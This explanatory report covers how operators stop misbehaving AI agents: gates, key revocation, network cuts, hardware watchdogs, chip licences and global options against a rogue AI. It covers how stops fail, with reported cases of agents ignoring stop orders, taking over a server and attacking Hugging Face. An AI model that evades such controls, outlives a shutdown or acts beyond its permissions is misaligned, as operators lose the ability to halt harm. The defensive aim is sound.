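Khan's program, SoundGate, is an external gate. Each tool submits its action to the gate and carries it out only if the gate releases it. An action's identity consists of the run it belongs to and a fixed name, such as "refund for order 4417". The gate goes through the following cases in order and gives the first answer that applies:

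| What the gate receives | Answer |
|---|---|
| A refund from a cancelled run | Refuse |
| A refund it has already released in this run | Refuse as a repeat |
| A refund that a clerk has rejected | Refuse |
| A refund that needs approval | Hold until a clerk decides |
| Any other refund | Release |

If the shop requires approval for both refunds in the broken-goods claim, the gate holds the mug refund as well as the lamp refund. The framework still runs both steps in parallel, but neither issues a refund. If a step restarts after a pause and resubmits the same refund, the gate rejects it. If a tool keeps running after a cancellation, the gate also rejects any refund it submits.

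In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure he had measured on all six frameworks and released nothing improperly when he repeated the 1,200 live runs. Connecting a tool took the same 22 lines of code in each Python framework, though finding every tool in a large program would take longer.

Khan ran 20 retail episodes with the gate and 20 without to measure how much it delayed actions and whether it wrongly refused any. The gate, which approved everything automatically, added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each real action and refused none of the 20 actions. With so few actions, the wrongful refusal rate could still be as high as 14%, so the delay is the more reliable result. The shop would need a version that saves each decision to disk before answering in order to survive a crash. That version takes roughly 10 milliseconds per decision, or about 0.2 seconds per minute at 20 refunds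 a minute.

Khan checked the gate's decision rules with mathematical proofs and exhaustive searches of small cases. Random testing had earlier shown that the gate could release one held action twice, and the searches exposed a second error. He corrected both. The proofs cover only a model of the rules, which further tests compare with the program, so errors elsewhere in the software remain possible.

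The gate is fail-safe in that an action doesn't go ahead if the gate can't respond. But if the tool crashes after receiving a release and before paying, the gate has already recorded the refund as released, so it blocks the second attempt and the customer isn't paid until a clerk notices. A held refund can also wait forever if no clerk decides, but the shop can add a timer that rejects it after, say, an hour.

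The gate also can't recall a released refund that the provider is processing. It detects repeats only within one run, so if a customer writes twice and starts two runs, the shop's order records have to catch the second refund. It enforces decisions without checking whether they are right. It would have released Saturday's 160 wrong refunds if they hadn't needed approval, and a clerk worn down by approval requests could still have approved them.

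The gate works only if every real action passes through it. If a developer adds a tool for issuing gift vouchers and forgets to connect it to the gate, vouchers will still go out during a pause. Khan had the operating system enforce this condition. He ran the five Python frameworks on a restricted network where tools could reach only the gate, so an unconnected tool got an error. Tools that act by writing to a shared file, without using the network, need a separate restriction.

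## Cutting off credentials, network and computing power

If an agent can reach the payment provider without going through the external gate, staff have to take away something it needs to act. They can stop its running program or its copies, cancel its waiting work, revoke its credentials (the keys and logins that let it into other systems), block its network connections, shut down the service that runs its model, or cut its electricity. Any one of these steps can leave something running, so a dependable stop combines several.

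### Seven things to cut

| What the agent needs | How people cut it | How fast the cut works | What can survive | Who holds the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its process (the running program) | Kill it on the server | Usually within seconds | Queued work, other copies, automatic restarts | The shop's technicians |
| Queued work | Freeze or empty the queue | Seconds | Refunds past the commit point | Whoever runs the queue |
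| Copies and sub-agents | Kill each one and block new ones | Seconds with a complete list, much longer without | Any copy missing from the list | The shop or its hosting company |
| Credentials | Revoke the keys and logins | At once if the service checks every request, otherwise after a delay | Actions that use other credentials | The finance department and the payment provider |
| Network routes | Block traffic at a firewall | At once for new connections; open ones may continue | Work inside the shop's own network | The shop's network staff or its cloud company |
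| The model service | Refuse the agent's requests | From the next request | Scripts the agent has already started; another model | The model's provider |
| Electricity | Switch off the servers' supply | At once, unless backup power takes over | Copies at other sites | The data centre's operator |

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its job. On many systems, it keeps running after the first agent stops. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warns that operators can't always see the sub-agents and secondary tasks that an agent starts.

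The guidance recommends a register of approved agents, which staff regularly compare with the agents that are running. Other systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the register. A forgotten copy is then much less dangerous, because it can run but can't get into any system that checks the register.

Cutting off an agent's model prevents it from making new decisions, but doesn't stop any script the agent has already started. For example, a script working through a list of 500 customers will carry on to the end of the list if it doesn't need the model.

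### After the process dies

Killing a process may not stop the wrong refunds, even though the agent disappears from the technician's screen. In a simpler version of the shop, without the latching stop and the separate start command, two copies of the agent are running during the rush of late-parcel messages. Each issues 20 wrong refunds a minute. Another 60 are waiting in a queue, which a separate program will empty over the next ten minutes. If a technician who knows of only one copy kills it, the other copy and the queue program will keep issuing refunds.

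The hosting service restarts crashed programs automatically, and it can't tell a crash from a deliberate kill. After 30 seconds it starts the agent again. The following refunds go out in the ten minutes after the kill:

| Where the refunds come from | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The killed copy, after its restart | 190 | $9,500 |
| The second copy | 200 | $10,000 |
| The queue | 60 | $3,000 |
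| Total | 450 | $22,500 |

If the technician had done nothing, the total would have been 460, so the kill has saved the shop $500.

Revoking the payment key instead would have stopped refunds from all three sources, but not the emails promising customers money. The shop therefore needs to list every credential the agent uses and know who can revoke each one on a Saturday.

### When a revoked key stops working

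Revoking a key doesn't always take effect at once. When a program logs in with its key, many services give it a token, a temporary pass that the program sends with each later request. Some services look up every token in a central list, so a revoked one fails on the next request. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time. This is faster and works even if the central list is unavailable, but these services keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

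If a token lasts *L* minutes and the shop revokes the key at a random moment, the token has *L*/2 minutes left on average and *L* at most. The refund agent costs the shop $1,000 a minute, so with a one-hour token the shop loses an average of $30,000 and at most $60,000 after the revocation. With a five-minute token, it loses an average of $2,500 and at most $5,000.

A short-lived token works like a heartbeat signal, because the agent loses its access unless another system keeps renewing it. As with a heartbeat signal, a fault in that other system also cuts the agent off. An agent that issues refunds for a shop using five-minute tokens needs 288 renewals a day, and the refunds stop within five minutes if the system that issues the tokens fails. A shop can tolerate that, but a hospital might choose a longer token lifetime.

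The joint guidance recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and having a central service check an agent's identity and permission at every request. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an attacker uses an agent's stored permissions to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Changing the central record of permissions wouldn't stop an agent that relies on stored ones, because it no longer checks the record.

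The guidance also warns against sharing one key among several agents, since anyone who steals it can pose as any of them. Sharing also makes an agent harder to stop. If the refund agent uses the same key as the program that takes customers' payments, revoking the key also stops customer payments, so the finance department will hesitate to do it.

### Denying connections by default

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies behind the joint guidance, published its own further advice on August 20, 2026. Formal guidance will eventually replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice followed a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes a government-backed assessment in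 July that found 19 instances, across 10 test runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious instance, an agent tried to attack an open-source software project through its supply chain. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no sign of real harm.

*NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "'pull the plug' and halt autonomous AI agent activity immediately" when they detect an incident or someone reports one. The NCSC adds that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that staff may also need controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model.

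These cuts are much easier if the agent has few connections to begin with. The NCSC recommends blocking network connections by default where possible and allowing only those to approved destinations on an allowlist. It describes four levels of restriction, from unlimited access to no outside network, with the model running locally. The refund agent can't work at the strictest level because it has to reach the payment provider, but its allowlist could have three entries, for the provider, the mail server and the model service. In an emergency, staff would delete those entries and close any open connections. If the agent had free access to the internet, staff would have to think of every route it might use.

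If an allowlist is too rigid, the NCSC suggests a proxy, a separate program that relays the agent's traffic and asks a person to approve unusual destinations. A proxy can also add the credentials to each request, so that the agent never sees them. This makes the credentials harder to steal and the agent easier to stop. Because the agent has no payment key to save in a script or pass to a sub-agent, closing the proxy stops every payment that relied on it.

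The NCSC also advises running the agent, its supporting systems and its model separately where possible. If all three share one server, a technician who switches it off may lose the logs and the stop control along with the agent.

The barrier may still fail. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit faults in the controls around them, and it asks organisations to use several layers of isolation and check their configuration regularly. The advice is sensible engineering, but Turner mentions the research and experiments behind it without giving results, so it doesn't show how often such a stop works in practice. The shop can measure this by starting a test copy of the agent, making the cuts and timing how long each connection stays open.

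### One product that blocks credentials

Some companies sell this kind of stop ready-made. MuleSoft, part of the business-software company Salesforce, offers one called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the order to halt "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it".

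Being able to choose the scope of a stop makes it easier to act on a slight suspicion. For the shop, a request might be one refund, a session might be one customer's conversation, and the account would include every agent the company runs on the service. A clerk who sees one odd refund can stop it without halting the others.

Blocking credentials is also a good way to cut off an agent, for the reasons above. But Axios's only source for the claim about evasion is the company itself, and the claim can't be true of access that the product doesn't control. Blocking the managed credentials won't stop an agent from using a payment key that a developer pasted directly into a script, or an old token that a service still accepts. A buyer should ask which of its agents' credentials the product manages, and how long each outside service takes to stop accepting revoked ones.

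### A watchdog on its own processor

A stop that runs on the same server as the agent is vulnerable if the agent takes over the server. In September 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA announced Sentry, which runs on the BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles the server's network traffic. In one of NVIDIA's systems, the BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model. NVIDIA pairs Sentry with OpenShell, a program that confines each agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment on the server's main processor (NVIDIA, 2026).

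This arrangement resembles the safety relay beside a factory machine. An agent that broke out of its sandbox and took control of the server's operating system would still have to send its requests to the model through the other processor. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, Sentry checks the traffic between agents, models and outside services against the operator's rules and can block access or cut an agent's communications. Operators can add AI models that look for unusual behaviour.

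NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its software boundary. That is fast enough for the refund agent, which issues one refund every three seconds, but the speed only helps if Sentry recognises the problem. On the Saturday of the late parcels, the clerk took six minutes to notice the problem. Each $50 refund was a permitted payment to a permitted destination, so a rule against leaving the software boundary wouldn't have caught any of them. The shop would have needed a rule about refunds, such as a maximum number per hour.

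Hardwareluxx similarly notes that Sentry's reliability is still an open question and depends on the operator's rules and on whether the monitoring recognises bad behaviour. It adds that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. A separate processor removes some common-cause failures, but a design error or a stolen NVIDIA signing key could still affect both.

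*Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) uses the popular name, "kill switch", for Nvidia's Sentry. Sentry is a reference design, a plan that other manufacturers can build from, and it can stop agents only on servers that have it. It cannot stop an agent that has copied itself to an ordinary rented server.

### The red button in the data centre

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, usually near an exit, that cuts power to the equipment in the room. Its main purpose is to protect people from electric shock and let firefighters enter safely. It would also halt any agent running on the servers it disconnects, though it isn't designed to control misbehaving software.

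The backup power that protects data centres from outages also makes it harder to stop an agent by cutting the power. If the public supply fails, batteries take over immediately and keep the servers running for some minutes while diesel generators start. Opening only the main supply switch therefore leaves the agent running. An emergency power-off has to cut the public supply, disconnect the batteries from the servers and prevent the generators from taking over.

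People sometimes press the button by accident. A visitor may mistake it for the button that opens the door, or a technician may knock it while moving equipment. The servers then stop mid-task, which can damage data, and staff may need hours to restore everything. Suppose somebody presses a room's button by mistake once every ten years, while a real emergency requires it once a century. Ten out of eleven presses will then be mistakes. A hinged cover and a clear label are better solutions than removing the button, which the operator may want to do. However, the cover turns the stop into two actions, while the machinery standard ISO 13850 specifies one.

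A shutdown button stops the machines in only one room, even if it works perfectly. Large online services run at several sites and use failover, in which the remaining sites take over the work of one that stops responding. As with Knight Capital's eight servers, each extra site is another place where one failure leaves the system running. If a service has ten sites and a stop has a 99% chance of working at each, it has only about a 90% chance of working at all ten, assuming failures are independent.

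The shop should therefore turn off failover for the agent before it cuts anything else, or store the "stopped" setting where every site reads it. For an ordinary company, cutting power is the last resort among these controls, because it also shuts down every other customer's servers in the room, and a company that rents its servers doesn't control the power switch.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

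In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed applying the default-off pattern to the chips themselves. Each high-performance AI chip for data centres would have a security module. The module would check that the chip's built-in software is valid and up to date and, where the rules require it, that the chip has a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. If any check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

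The licence is an enabling switch, so the chip stops when a renewal doesn't arrive. Nobody has to find the chip, reach it or send it a command to shut it down. An owner who disconnects the chip from the internet to escape control also stops it from receiving renewals.

Chip licences would be a slow way to stop an AI system, though Axios presents them as a possible ultimate kill switch. If licences last 30 days, a chip runs for an average of 15 days after the regulator decides not to renew. In that time the refund agent would issue $21.6 million in wrong refunds. Hour-long licences would work faster, but a fault at the licensing office could then halt data centres around the world within the hour. CNAS mainly intended licences for slower problems. It describes export control as an especially promising early use, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. Later, licences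 might help to enforce international agreements on training large AI models.

Much of the technology already exists. The iPhone uses similar mechanisms to block the installation of unauthorised programs, and some commercial hardware already needs a licence to run. CNAS acknowledges that such products don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. A licensed chip would have to, since its owner may be the person trying to defeat the licence. CNAS suggests starting with chips that show permanent traces of tampering, which is enough if inspectors can visit, and working towards chips that resist tampering altogether. It estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work.

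That estimate covers the engineering but not whether companies would agree to it. NVIDIA has since released software that shows data-centre operators where their chips are and how they are running. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can't disable a chip or change its behaviour, and that NVIDIA designed it that way to head off fears of back doors and kill switches under the manufacturer's control. Operators can also decline to install it, so Jacobs doubts that it will do much against smuggling. Since NVIDIA was careful to rule out remote shutdown, it would probably not add it unless governments or customers insisted.

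### Who else could use the switch

Any switch that can halt an agent can also halt it at the wrong time, so it attracts attackers. An attacker who gets into the shop's stop control can close its refund desk, at a cost of about $200 an hour. Breaking into a chip-licensing office could let an attacker stop the computers that run AI services for hospitals and banks, and the attacker might demand a ransom to restart them.

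One defence is to give the stop control as little power as possible. The shop's stop can only withhold permission to pay, so someone who steals it can cause an outage but can't send money. Another is to protect stops more strictly when they affect more agents. A clerk acting alone can stop the refund agent, while halting every agent in the company might take two managers. Requiring two people makes the larger stop slower, which is acceptable only if the smaller one is available in the meantime.

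Licences allow a more robust arrangement. Suppose three independent bodies can each sign a renewal, and a chip needs signatures from any two to keep running. An attacker who takes over one body can neither halt the chips nor keep an unlicensed one running. A second objection is that the switch concentrates power. Whoever can refuse a renewal can threaten a competitor, a critic or a foreign state, and the threat may work even if no one carries it out. Requiring two signatures also limits what one government or company can do alone.

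CNAS replies that its proposal needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, because a chip could prove certain facts about its work without revealing the data. In December of the same year, CNAS (2024) conceded that hardware controls can be desirable or undesirable. Its example of a desirable control is Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that deters theft and protects the customer's privacy. But the Secure Enclave mostly serves the person who bought the phone, whereas an operating licence lets someone else overrule the buyer. Privacy protections don't address the worry about who decides, though shared signatures, published grounds for refusal and a right of appeal would partly address it. These safeguards would also slow each refusal, which matters more for an agent that is already causing harm than for smuggled chips.

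Countries would also have to cooperate. CNAS thinks this is feasible because a small number of allied countries contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, and it names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as important partners for the United States. If those countries agreed, every new leading chip could include the module. The argument is strongest for manufacturing, because CNAS says the system would also need a record of who owns each chip and, in some cases, inspections. Many more governments would have to agree to inspections, which would take place wherever the chips are in use. The system would not affect chips without a security module, including most of those that companies had already bought, and a country outside the agreement could eventually make its own chips.

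### Machines that belong to someone else

Many developers publish their models for anyone to download, and thieves can copy unpublished ones. Once a model is running on a stranger's computer, the developer can't cut off anything the model needs.

Other people may still be able to act. A cloud company can close a customer's account, a bank can freeze a payment and a website can block an address, but they first have to know which activity belongs to the agent. RAND's *Infinite Potential* had participants play senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and found that identifying who was behind the attack was a key need in shaping the international response. The NCSC encourages operators to make their agents easier to identify by labelling outgoing messages and using traceable internet addresses. With such labels, Hugging Face might have known in July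 whose agents were attacking it and asked OpenAI to stop them. Labelling depends on honest operators, though, because a criminal would leave the labels off.

Licensed chips would allow a stop to reach data centres owned by others. CNAS proposes licences mainly for data-centre chips, with at most limited controls on consumer chips, so the licences would not stop a model small enough to run on a home computer.

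*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an AI outside human control. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread, or soon will spread, around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates a voltage in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, or 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, leaving 50 volts across the same antenna, and large computing facilities may be well shielded. One explosion produces a strong pulse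 over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

The pulses would probably do more harm to electricity grids, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that the option is highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances, and that nobody can know how well it would work without trying it.

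Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage. Governments could interfere with the system that directs traffic between networks, disrupt the one that translates website names into addresses, or disconnect important cables and equipment. This might keep the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating, but it would also cut off essential services. Vermeer doubts a shutdown would be complete, because the internet has so many alternative routes. His third option is to release specialised AI programs to find and stop the rogue one. This would be more precise, but it is speculative, and these programs might also escape control.

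Vermeer finds none of the three likely to be reliable. He argues for planning and international coordination before a crisis and, above all, for preventing one. His scenario is deliberately severe, since he assumes an AI that can survive without people to maintain its machines. He was looking for measures with global reach, so he leaves out local ones such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres, though he considers these likely to be critical parts of a wider strategy. His pessimism therefore doesn't apply to an operator who cuts off an agent while it still depends on keys, networks and servers the operator controls.

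## Who or what triggers the stop, and how fast

An agent that is doing harm continues until someone or something cuts off its keys, network routes or power supply. The time to stop it includes noticing the problem, deciding to act, reaching a working control and waiting for it to take effect, and any of these steps can go wrong. At Davis station, riders saw the trapped man but none pressed the button. Knight Capital's staff saw the unwanted positions as soon as trading began, but they had no clear procedure for disconnecting the system.

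### Where the minutes go

On the Saturday of the late parcels, a clerk stopped the refund agent within eight minutes. Suppose a similar fault appears one Sunday evening, when only one clerk is on duty. She checks the refund log every 20 minutes, so on average a fault has been running for ten minutes when she sees it. She isn't sure she's allowed to stop the agent, so she spends five minutes trying to phone the manager. She then takes two minutes to get to the office computer that has the stop control. The refund tool takes another minute to read the new setting.

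| Step | Minutes | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 | 200 | $10,000 |
| Deciding | 5 | 100 | $5,000 |
| Reaching the control | 2 | 40 | $2,000 |
| Taking effect | 1 | 20 | $1,000 |
| Total | 18 | 360 | $18,000 |

A faster switch would save the shop at most $1,000, because it shortens only the last step. The shop could save up to $7,000 for almost nothing by telling clerks in advance that they don't need permission and by putting the stop button next to the log. Checking the log every ten minutes would save another $5,000 on average, but the clerk would get less other work done.

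The shop can measure all four steps during its regular tests of the stop. The manager plants a harmless fake fault without warning the clerk on duty, then times how long it takes for refunds to stop. Starting the test when someone presses the button would leave out 17 of the 18 minutes.

### Limits that act without a person

A program that tracks the money refunded can detect a fault and trigger the stop by itself. If the external gate blocks all further refunds once the wrong ones total $2,000, the Sunday fault ends after two minutes and 40 refunds, which saves $16,000.

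The program can't distinguish wrong refunds from correct ones. The agent pays out $1,000 a minute on an ordinary day too, so a $2,000 cap on all refunds would stop it every two minutes. The cap has to apply to something that is rare in normal work and common in a fault. For the late parcels, the shop could cap refunds for goods still in transit, which it almost never has reason to pay. But this cap would miss a fault that refunded delivered goods twice, so the shop needs several caps and has to anticipate the likely faults.

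Payments can also exceed the cap. If two copies of the agent each keep their own count, they can pay out $4,000 together, so the count should be kept in one place outside the agent. If the count resets at midnight, a fault that starts a minute earlier can cost $3,000. A rolling 24-hour count avoids this. Once triggered, the cap should stay triggered until it is reset, because otherwise the agent will start paying again as old refunds drop out of the count.

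A rate limit restricts how fast the agent can act. This reduces the losses when people react slowly, but it doesn't end the harm. If the gate allowed only five refunds a minute for goods in transit, losses over the clerk's 18 minutes would be $4,500 instead of $18,000. With the $2,000 cap as well, the payments would end after eight minutes.

A watchdog timer is a countdown that a program has to keep resetting. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero, and in many devices the watchdog then restarts the program. For an agent, it is safer to withdraw permission and wait for a person, since a restart may repeat whatever the agent was doing. The program should reset the countdown only after it completes a piece of real work. If a separate routine resets it every few seconds, that routine may keep running after the rest of the program has frozen.

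A watchdog wouldn't have caught the late-parcel fault, because the agent was running normally and would have restarted the countdown after every wrong refund. Some watchdogs also act if a program restarts the countdown too early, which can catch one stuck in a fast loop.

With a heartbeat, the shop's monitoring computer signals the refund tool every 15 seconds that it is still checking the refunds, and the tool stops paying if it receives no signal for 60 seconds. This protects against a monitor that crashes without anyone noticing. At 20 refunds a minute, the tool can pay up to 20 more refunds, worth $1,000 in total, after the connection breaks. The average is about 17 or 18, because the connection usually breaks some seconds after the last signal arrived.

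A 15-second limit would reduce the maximum to five refunds, but a single lost signal would stop the agent. If 1% of the 5,760 daily signals get lost, the agent would stop about 58 times a day for no reason. With the 60-second limit, the agent stops only if four signals in a row go missing, which would happen about once in 48 years if the losses are independent. False stops will be more common than that because losses often happen together, for example when a router restarts. The longer limit still prevents most false stops, but adds $750 of risk.

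### How sure to be before stopping

Some warnings are too uncertain to justify stopping an agent automatically. A monitor might show that refunds to one town have doubled, which could be due to a fault in the agent or a broken delivery van. The person who receives the alarm has to weigh the cost of a false stop, *C*, against the harm a stop would prevent, *H*.

If the alarm is real with probability *p*, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the shop pays *C* for nothing when the alarm is false. Carrying on has an expected cost of *pH*. Stopping is therefore the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

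*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Suppose a stop in the week before Christmas costs the shop $5,000 in overtime and lost orders, and a real fault would otherwise run for 95 minutes and cost $95,000. The threshold for stopping is a 5% chance that the fault is real (5,000/100,000), so the clerk should stop the agent even if she thinks the alarm is probably false.

She still needs an estimate of *p*, and people often get this wrong by looking only at how good the monitor is. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the hours without one. If there is a fault in one hour out of 1,000, the probability that an alarm is real is

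0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 8%.

The probability that an alarm is real is above the threshold for stopping, although eleven out of twelve alarms are false. Over twelve alarms, the shop spends $55,000 on false stops and avoids $95,000 of losses. If the monitor raised false alarms twice as often, the probability would fall to about 4%, and it would no longer be worth stopping on an alarm alone.

A clerk who has stopped the agent eleven times over false alarms will be reluctant to stop it a twelfth time. Her manager can help by telling her beforehand to expect mostly false alarms, and by judging each stop by whether it was reasonable given what she knew.

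A short check may be better than stopping at once or ignoring the alarm. With an 8% chance of a real fault, letting the agent run five more minutes has an expected cost of about $410. If the check reliably identifies false alarms, it avoids an expected $4,600 in unnecessary stops. The check needs a deadline, after which the clerk stops the agent unless she has found a harmless explanation. Without a deadline, she may keep looking while losses grow, as Knight's technicians did.

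In an ordinary week, an hour's pause costs only $200, or about $17 for five minutes, so she should stop the agent first and check afterwards. The calculation counts only the shop's losses. If the agent can harm outsiders, *H* has to include their losses too.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez, a law professor, studied what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Of its 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, he used 80 to develop his questions and applied those questions to the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. The 80% figure quoted earlier is based on the remaining 1,213.

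Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident by what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements with a fixed procedure and personally decided the cases that involved physical harm or autonomous systems.

In 972 incidents, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Perez includes cases where the system was withdrawn only afterward. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days.

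Institutions triggered most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or infrastructure providers in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32. Institutions usually act over days or months, so most of these stops would have been far too slow for the refund agent. Even Microsoft's quick withdrawal of Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages in 2016, took up to a day.

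Among the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was available in 340 but nobody used it. In the other 632, Perez judged that a stop was possible but that something was missing. This was either the legal or institutional power to stop the system or the technical means to do it:

| Type of harm | Power missing | Technical means missing | Share where power was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
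| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The split also depended on how autonomous the system was. The authority to stop the system was missing in 87% of the non-agentic cases but only 14% of the agentic ones, which usually lacked the technical means. A shop already has the authority to stop its own agent, so only the technical gap concerns it. But the agentic group has just 35 cases, and only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Most of the others involved vehicles and robots.

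Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle, but he counted a stop as possible even if it would have needed technology nobody had yet built. One example is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the car's cameras didn't distinguish a white lorry from the bright sky. The finding therefore doesn't show that anyone at the time could have prevented all these harms.

The split between missing power and missing technology depends heavily on how deepfakes and other fabricated content are classified. Perez put them under missing power because he considered the main gap to be the lack of a legal duty and a remedy across borders. He acknowledges that reliably screening such content beforehand isn't technically feasible either, so another researcher could move many of these cases to missing technology.

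Disagreement between the language models adds further uncertainty. Before Perez resolved these cases, the models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, and in about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what had stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but the feasibility judgements are clearly less reliable than the others.

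Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed his data for five. He had picked difficult cases, so this isn't the error rate for the whole set. He reports that the main pattern holds if he uses only the incidents on which both models agreed, and that settling the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

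The 80% figure doesn't measure how often emergency stops fail, because the database collects things that went wrong, and few people report a fault that someone stopped before it did damage. Many of the incidents are also deepfakes, biased decisions or false statements, for which nobody had built any kind of emergency stop.

Autonomous systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic ones. They may alarm people more or do more visible harm. Perez can't tell which, and he warns that the models' judgements of autonomy were among the least consistent.

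### Summer Yue's inbox

A person may notice a problem in time but be unable to reach a working control, as happened to Summer Yue, the Meta safety researcher whose email agent ignored her instructions in February 2026. Goldman (2026) reports that Yue had tried the agent, OpenClaw, on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then connected it to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to delete but wait for her approval.

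Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about such tools, reproduces her explanation. The real inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its working memory, replacing earlier text with a shorter summary, and it lost her instruction to wait. The test inbox had been too small to trigger compaction.

Yue was away from the computer and saw the agent's messages on her phone. Willison describes screenshots in which she asks at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, tells it at 6:01 not to do that, and orders it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. The agent kept deleting. Yue said she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

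ICAEW reports that the Meta AI director switched off the computer, which doesn't quite match what she wrote. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she told the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". Killing the processes also stops the agent from outside, so the case supports the same conclusion.

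Yue decided to intervene within about a minute of her first question. She then spent at least two minutes sending orders to the program that had gone wrong. Nobody has published when she reached the computer, so the total time it took to stop the program is unknown. With a button on her phone that killed the process directly, she would not have needed to send the messages or run to the computer.

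Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that it attempted to delete emails. One command in the screenshots was meant to remove everything older than February 15 except messages on a list to keep, which suggests that the loss was large but not total.

### How often users interrupt an agent

Yue's difficulty was unusual because most people who interrupt an agent are sitting at the computer where it runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code users interrupt a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%.

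Experienced users also let the agent run without approvals more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th. Anthropic infers that they monitor the agent and step in when needed, instead of checking every action beforehand. The two trends fit that explanation, but people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early, and they may set harder tasks that need more correction.

The interruptions were rarely emergencies. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't count those separately. Designers would also need to know how often users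 should have interrupted and didn't, which the study can't show.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who is watching will soon see a result. But the longest turns, about one in 1,000, had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people watch a screen for that long. At the refund agent's pace, 45 unwatched minutes would cost $45,000.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Stopping to ask helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure. It wouldn't have helped with the late parcels, because the refund agent treated every question it received as a clear claim.

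### Hugging Face: who noticed and who stopped it

The attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a slow stop. The table below follows OpenAI's August technical report. The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the dates when the attack began and reached Hugging Face's main systems come from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

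| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation can continue. |
| July 5 | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal server. It takes the server offline and revokes their credentials. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
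| July 9 | The first recorded action of the attack takes place. |
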